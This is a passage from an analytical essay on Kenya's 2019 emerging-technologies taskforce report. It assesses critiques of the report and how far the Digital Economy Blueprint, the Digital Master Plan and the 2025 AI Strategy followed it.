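| Surveillance and loss of privacy | Systems for managing patients' consent | Limits on what the state itself collects |
| Biased or badly trained systems | Local research, and testing in sandboxes | Checks on systems that the government runs |
| Weaponisation | Enforcement of the cybercrimes law | Drones and other physical weapons |

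The report therefore comes closest to offering a remedy for bias, and it offers none for job losses. Its position on privacy is the most awkward, because the taskforce endorsed Huduma Namba and wanted the government to be the main collector of data.

### Nyabola's critique

Nyabola complained that Kenya's policy did not clearly define AI, which made the social risks difficult to judge. The complaint is fair, since even Walubengo, a member of the taskforce, used two different definitions. Her distinction between narrow AI, which does one task, and general AI is less helpful. She treats the government's interest in public services as a move towards general AI, but a narrow program that only decides who receives a farm subsidy could do great harm. Her distinction between industrial uses and those that affect people's rights is a better guide to risk, because a wrong match in a police database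 can put someone in jail, which is worse than the money lost through a wrong prediction about a factory machine.

She was also right that ledgers received more attention. Walubengo's Nation column after the handover defines AI in one sentence and then describes the report almost entirely in terms of blockchain. The twelve recommendations listed by BitcoinKE do not mention AI separately, although a cryptocurrency site would naturally stress blockchain.

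Nyabola overstated her criticism on privacy. She wrote that the taskforce had not factored major privacy concerns into its plans for using AI, yet her own summary includes state surveillance among the risks it named. According to Business Daily, the taskforce also proposed consent systems for medical records and rewards for patients who share their data with researchers. The rewards partly answer another of her criticisms, that universities had used data given freely by Kenyans to develop medical tools and then founded companies to profit from them. Her privacy argument still holds in part, because the taskforce named the risk but hardly accounted for it in its larger plan. It wanted the state to gather vast amounts of data and listed profitability among the desirable results.

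The report's timing is a partial excuse, because Kenya had no general data protection law when the taskforce finished its work. Kenyatta signed the Data Protection Act only in November 2019, four months after the handover. But a bill was already awaiting action in April 2019. The taskforce could have pressed for it, as it did for enforcement of the cybercrimes law, but neither Nyabola nor Business Daily records that it did. Nyabola says lawsuits over Huduma Namba forced the government to pass the Act in haste.

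According to *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, by the law firm CMS, the Act gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. This includes profiling, in which a program uses personal data to judge or predict someone's behaviour. A refused loan could well qualify. However, the right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent, and a lender would probably rely on contract or consent. The lender would still have to tell the applicant that the decision was automated, and the applicant could ask for a new decision. The right might also not apply if an employee approved whatever the program recommended, because the decision would then not be based "solely" on automated processing.

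The Act provided part of the privacy remedy that the taskforce had left out, but it was not written as a law on AI. In 2025, Ariana Issaias, a partner at the law firm Bowmans, still considered the Act and the cybercrimes law insufficient for AI's complexities, according to Press Portal's *Kenya Launches National Strategy For Responsible AI Development* (2025).

Nyabola's warning about political divisions is the most convincing. According to her summary, the taskforce described bias as a problem experienced in other jurisdictions and proposed using more Kenyan research and data to address it. But a program trained on records from Kenya's old identity system could flag applications from minority groups as suspicious, even if Kenyans had built it in Nairobi.

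### Claims in later surveys

Some later writers have credited the taskforce with more than it did. Tapo and colleagues describe the report as giving direction on a roadmap to uphold human rights, and Tech Policy Press' *Kenya must update its regulatory frameworks to keep pace with AI* uses nearly the same words. The ministry's announcement, by Korir, has a similar sentence about a roadmap for "emerging technologies" that does not mention human rights. The claim has some basis, since Akello cites page 44 for the recommendation that policies should protect human rights, but recommending such policies is much less than providing a roadmap.

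The taskforce's report came out in 2019, and its mandate was wider than writing a national AI strategy. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) states instead that Kenya set up the taskforce with the explicit goal of writing such a strategy, and that the taskforce presented an "AI strategy report" in 2022. The 2022 date may come from confusion with the Digital Master Plan, which begins that year.

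*State of NLP in Kenya* (2024), a survey of language technology, says the government officially integrated the taskforce's AI suggestions into its economic development plans. As support, it lists organisations rather than plans. They include Data Science Africa, a non-profit, and the Communications Authority, which the survey dates to 1999, before the taskforce existed.

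## How far did the Digital Master Plan and later AI policy follow the report?

The Digital Economy Blueprint of 2019 and the Digital Master Plan of 2022 both mention the taskforce. The Master Plan also took up several of the taskforce's proposals, but gave emerging technologies only about 3% of the budget. The AI Strategy of 2025 shares some of the report's aims, but its account of earlier national policy credits the Blueprint and the Master Plan without mentioning the taskforce.

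A citation shows that a policy's drafters knew about the taskforce, but not that they changed anything because of it. Matching proposals are weak evidence of influence, since governments in many countries were discussing regulatory sandboxes and digital identity in 2019. Better evidence would be an official's account of rewriting a draft after reading the report, or a matching proposal that nobody in government had made before the taskforce did.

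### The Digital Economy Blueprint

Kenyatta unveiled the Ministry of ICT's *Digital Economy Blueprint* (2019) at a summit in Kigali on 15 May 2019, according to The Star's *Uhuru unveils digital economy plan in Kigali* (2019). Mucheru did not accept the taskforce's report until ten weeks later, but the Blueprint already advised Kenya to take account of what the taskforce had done and proposed.

The taskforce had announced in late 2018 that its findings were ready, so officials could have read them before the formal handover. The ministry may also have edited the Blueprint after the summit, though probably not much. The published text describes the data protection bill as still under discussion, so the text dates from before November 2019, when Kenyatta signed the Act. Since the Blueprint names none of the taskforce's recommendations, its drafters may have known only that a report was coming.

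The reference to the taskforce appears in an entry on distributed ledgers. The AI entry just above it defines the term and mentions health, farming and retail, but makes no recommendations. The ministry was therefore already treating the taskforce mainly as an authority on blockchain.

The taskforce valued blockchain because it would expose dishonest officials, whereas Kenya's Ministry of ICT warned in the Blueprint that criminals used it to conceal their identities. These views can both be right, because a bitcoin user can hide behind a string of characters, while a land ledger tied to national identity numbers would show which official had registered a sale. The Blueprint does not make this distinction. Elsewhere, it predicts that ordinary digitisation would bring the benefits the taskforce wanted from ledgers, with automated services leaving fewer opportunities for corruption and digital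 land records reducing fraud.

The Blueprint also called for a digital identity for every citizen and for payment services that work with one another. Both ideas could have arisen without the taskforce, because registration for Huduma Namba had begun and Pesalink was already running.

Regulation looks like a closer match. The ministry recommended five approaches to emerging technologies:

- adaptive regulation, which officials keep revising
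- regulatory sandboxes
- outcome-based regulation, which judges results instead of methods
- risk-weighted regulation, which is stricter where more could go wrong
- collaborative regulation, which aligns rules within and between countries

But the headings and most of the wording match a list in *The Future of Regulation*, a 2018 paper by the consultancy Deloitte. The Blueprint's support for sandboxes therefore seems to come from Deloitte rather than from the taskforce's recommendations.

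The ministry also urged regulators to promote "permissionless innovation", meaning that companies could launch new products without asking first. This fits poorly with sandboxes, which attract firms only when a rule restricts them. The risk-weighted approach could have resolved the conflict by requiring approval for a program that diagnoses cancer but not for one that recommends films. However, the drafters did not say which products would need approval.

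Kenya's Ministry of ICT proposed that a secretariat of officials, companies, universities and civic groups carry out the Blueprint. Five of the seven indicators for the chapter that mentions the taskforce concern data sharing and security, and the other two concern digital payments. None measures the use of AI or ledgers, so a secretariat could have met every target without consulting the taskforce's report.

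### The 2020 ICT policy

Mucheru issued his next major policy after the handover on 7 August 2020, in The Kenya Gazette's *The National Information Communications and Technology (ICT) Policy Guidelines, 2020* (2020). Lane's post to the KICTANet list, *The National Information Communications and Technology (ICT) Policy Guidelines, 2020* (2020), pointed out that the government had put the same document online at the end of 2019. A library catalogue dates Kenya's Ministry of ICT's *National Information, Communications and Technology (ICT) Policy* (2019) to November of that year, four months after the handover. A version already existed in 2016.

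In his foreword, Mucheru writes that the new policy was needed to fit Kenya's constitution and Vision 2030, the country's long-term development plan, and to keep up with technology. He does not mention the taskforce he had appointed. It is also absent from the preamble by Ochieng', his principal secretary, and from the overview that follows.

The policy covers the taskforce's technologies. Vellum's *Kenya ICT policy 2019 Highlights* lists "Deep Learning" and "Blockchain and Digital Currency" among ten technology trends, alongside the gig economy and faster wireless networks. The overview includes machine learning among several activities for which the government would provide infrastructure. It lists blockchain with identity management and cryptography as part of what businesses need to trade online. An ICT policy written in 2019 would probably have mentioned both technologies without the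 taskforce's advice.

One provision resembles the brain trust, the standing group of experts that the taskforce wanted. According to The Kenya Gazette, the government would reassess its research priorities every two years and set five new technology goals. It would then invest in those technologies and fund scholarships, grants and awards. These reviews would do some of the brain trust's work of looking ahead, but the overview leaves the choice of goals to the government and does not create a group of outside experts to advise on it.

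### What the Digital Master Plan kept

The ministry adopted its ten-year plan for digital investment on 12 April 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032*. Section 5.4, on emerging technologies, has the clearest link to the taskforce in any later policy. The planners credited the taskforce, reproduced a summary of its proposals and listed projects on distributed ledgers, digital assets and regulatory sandboxes. They knew the taskforce's proposals and included similar ones, so the report probably helped to shape the section. A survey that dates the report to 2022, the year of the plan, obscures this sequence.

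The planners changed at least one of the taskforce's proposals. Ogundeji reported that the taskforce had wanted a "digital asset framework" so that citizens could raise funds through initial coin offerings. The Master Plan applies the idea to registries instead. Registries depend on property law, while coin offerings depend on rules that protect investors, so a ministry could complete the Master Plan's project without making it easier for small companies to raise funds.

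The Digital Master Plan called for a new task force to write an AI research plan, although Kenya had already waited seventeen months for the first taskforce's report. The request makes sense if the planners thought the first taskforce had left the subject unfinished, which would fit the small share of its report devoted to AI. A research plan would also have to answer questions that the first taskforce had mostly left open, such as which universities should receive money and for what. However, leaving these questions to another task force delayed the decisions again.

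### Money and targets

The Digital Master Plan estimates that emerging technologies will cost about KSh 14.8 billion over ten years, out of KSh 484.2 billion for the whole plan. None of its 19 flagship programmes names AI or blockchain.

The 3% share somewhat understates the plan's value to the taskforce's agenda. A land ledger needs digital land records and reliable connections between offices, and the taskforce had wanted to automate the records first. Spending on networks and digital records could therefore help prepare for ledgers, even if the budget put it under other headings. But it would be just as useful to a government that had ruled out ledgers, so it is weak evidence of commitment to the taskforce's ideas.

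The target for emerging technologies was four projects. The taskforce had proposed more than four uses for ledgers, so the planners would have had to leave some out. A count of projects is also a poor measure of success. A trial that traced one drug through one hospital would count as much as a national land registry, and neither would have to reduce fraud to count. If the ministry had instead promised that by 2027 a buyer in any county could check a land title in ten minutes against two independent copies, anyone could have tested whether it had succeeded.

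Chesang (2023), a senator in the governing coalition, wrote in *Government's plan to deliver digital economy is gradually taking shape* that the government's promise to transform public services was "on course". His article, written sixteen months into the ten-year plan, stressed the plan's main concerns of digital records and services, skills and entrepreneurship. It is unclear which projects, if any, the ministry has counted towards its target of four. The digital assets law of 2025 would not obviously qualify, because it does not put a public register on a ledger.

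### The AI Strategy

Much had changed by the time the government published its AI Strategy in March 2025. Ruto had replaced Kenyatta as president in 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT that November, seven months after the ministry adopted the Master Plan, and AI had become a subject of its own instead of one item in a list of emerging technologies. These events could explain why Kenya wanted an AI strategy, even without the taskforce's influence.

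They may also explain why the drafters did not name the taskforce in their account of national policy. A new government had little reason to credit a six-year-old report that was mostly about blockchain. The drafters did credit two documents that cite the taskforce, so some of its ideas may have reached them indirectly. The report remains easier to find outside Kenya, where the OECD lists it as *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya* in its catalogue of national AI policies.

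The government prepared the Strategy differently from the taskforce's report. The taskforce, whose members came mostly from business, had relied on public submissions and hearings. According to the OECD, a working group and a steering committee guided the drafting of the Strategy through a series of workshops, and officials and people from the AI sector then reviewed the draft in further workshops. This gave the public bodies that would have to carry out the Strategy a chance to object before publication.

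The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) defines key terms in a section near the beginning and covers concerns about AI in Kenya in the next. The definitions at least address Nyabola's complaint that earlier policy never clearly defined AI.

The Strategy's main aim also differed from the taskforce's. The taskforce had presented AI mostly as a tool for government and for the Big Four Agenda. *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) says the Strategy aims to turn Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of home-grown solutions. A ministry could serve the taskforce's aim without advancing the Strategy's by using a foreign program to forecast drug shortages. Exporting is much harder because Kenyan firms must build something that buyers abroad prefer to American or Chinese products.

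The taskforce's report and the Strategy are most alike on local research. The report warned that systems trained abroad could fail in Kenya, and the Strategy's three pillars are AI infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. But many African researchers had made the same point about foreign data, and an official who wanted to build a domestic industry would have reached it anyway, so the similarity is poor evidence that the Strategy followed the report.

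| | Taskforce's report, 2019 | AI Strategy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of AI | Better public services and progress on the Big Four Agenda | A domestic industry that exports AI |
| First step in regulation | Sandboxes | A "soft" framework, with legislation later |
| Existing laws | Enforce the cybercrimes Act | Review employment, intellectual property and cybercrime laws |
| Measuring progress | Advice on how to develop a roadmap | Performance indicators for each theme |

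### From soft rules to legislation

According to the accounting firm EY (2025), the Master Plan identified a need for clearer rules and oversight of AI, and the Strategy addressed it in steps. The government would begin with a soft framework, meaning guidance without the force of law, and review existing laws. It would then legislate on AI and other emerging technologies as more people adopted them.

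Suppose a bank uses a program to rank job applicants, and the program ranks women too low. Under soft rules, a code of practice might recommend testing for this, but the bank could ignore it with few consequences. A revised employment law could let a rejected applicant demand an explanation. An AI law could let a regulator make the bank stop. A sandbox, the taskforce's preferred first step, would reveal the problem only if the bank or its supplier had agreed to take part.

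Starting with soft rules lets officials learn what goes wrong before Parliament writes the rules into law, but the programs can harm people in the meantime. Companies may not welcome the delay either. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) identifies the lack of responsive regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI. For example, a hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic program if it is unclear who is liable for a missed tumour. The Blueprint, by contrast, was concerned mostly with rules that slowed companies down.

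The Strategy also proposed harmonising digital, tax and cybersecurity laws across East and Central Africa so that companies could lawfully move data across borders. This could ease the data shortage the taskforce had described, because a Kenyan firm might also train a program on Ugandan and Rwandan records. Any weakness in one country's privacy rules would then also affect its neighbours.

### Carrying out the Strategy

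The government announced an implementation roadmap with five priorities on 31 December 2025, nine months after it launched the Strategy. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* lists the roadmap as "under deliberation". The Strategy has its own flagship projects, which CIPIT's *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* describes as ambitious. They give AI the prominence it lacked among the Master Plan's 19 programmes.

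Responsibility for AI has also moved closer to the centre of government. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* examines how a committee of ministers fits with the Strategy and existing law. The taskforce's brain trust would instead have monitored emerging technologies and their future applications, according to TokenPost. Ministers can settle a dispute between the health and ICT ministries over patient data, which outside experts cannot, but they still need expert advice because they are less likely to notice when a program's test results are misleading.

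Sandboxes have spread more widely than most of the taskforce's other ideas, but not yet in a form suited to AI. The taskforce proposed one for financial technology, according to TokenPost. The Communications Authority has a sandbox for ICT firms, which the OECD describes as a way for innovators and the regulator to work together. Neither is designed mainly to test whether AI systems treat people fairly, and participants at a 2026 meeting in Nairobi were still asking the government for a sandbox that would do this.

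Funding is the largest uncertainty. The Strategy would cost KSh 152 billion, or about $1.18 billion, and the government had not fully worked out how to pay for it, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. The Master Plan had set aside a tenth of that for all emerging technologies, over about twice the time. The two figures may not cover the same things, since an AI strategy can include data centres that the Master Plan would have counted as infrastructure. The Standard also mentioned a $1 billion fund for AI in development that the United Arab Emirates announced in November 2025, but even the whole fund would not cover the Strategy's cost.
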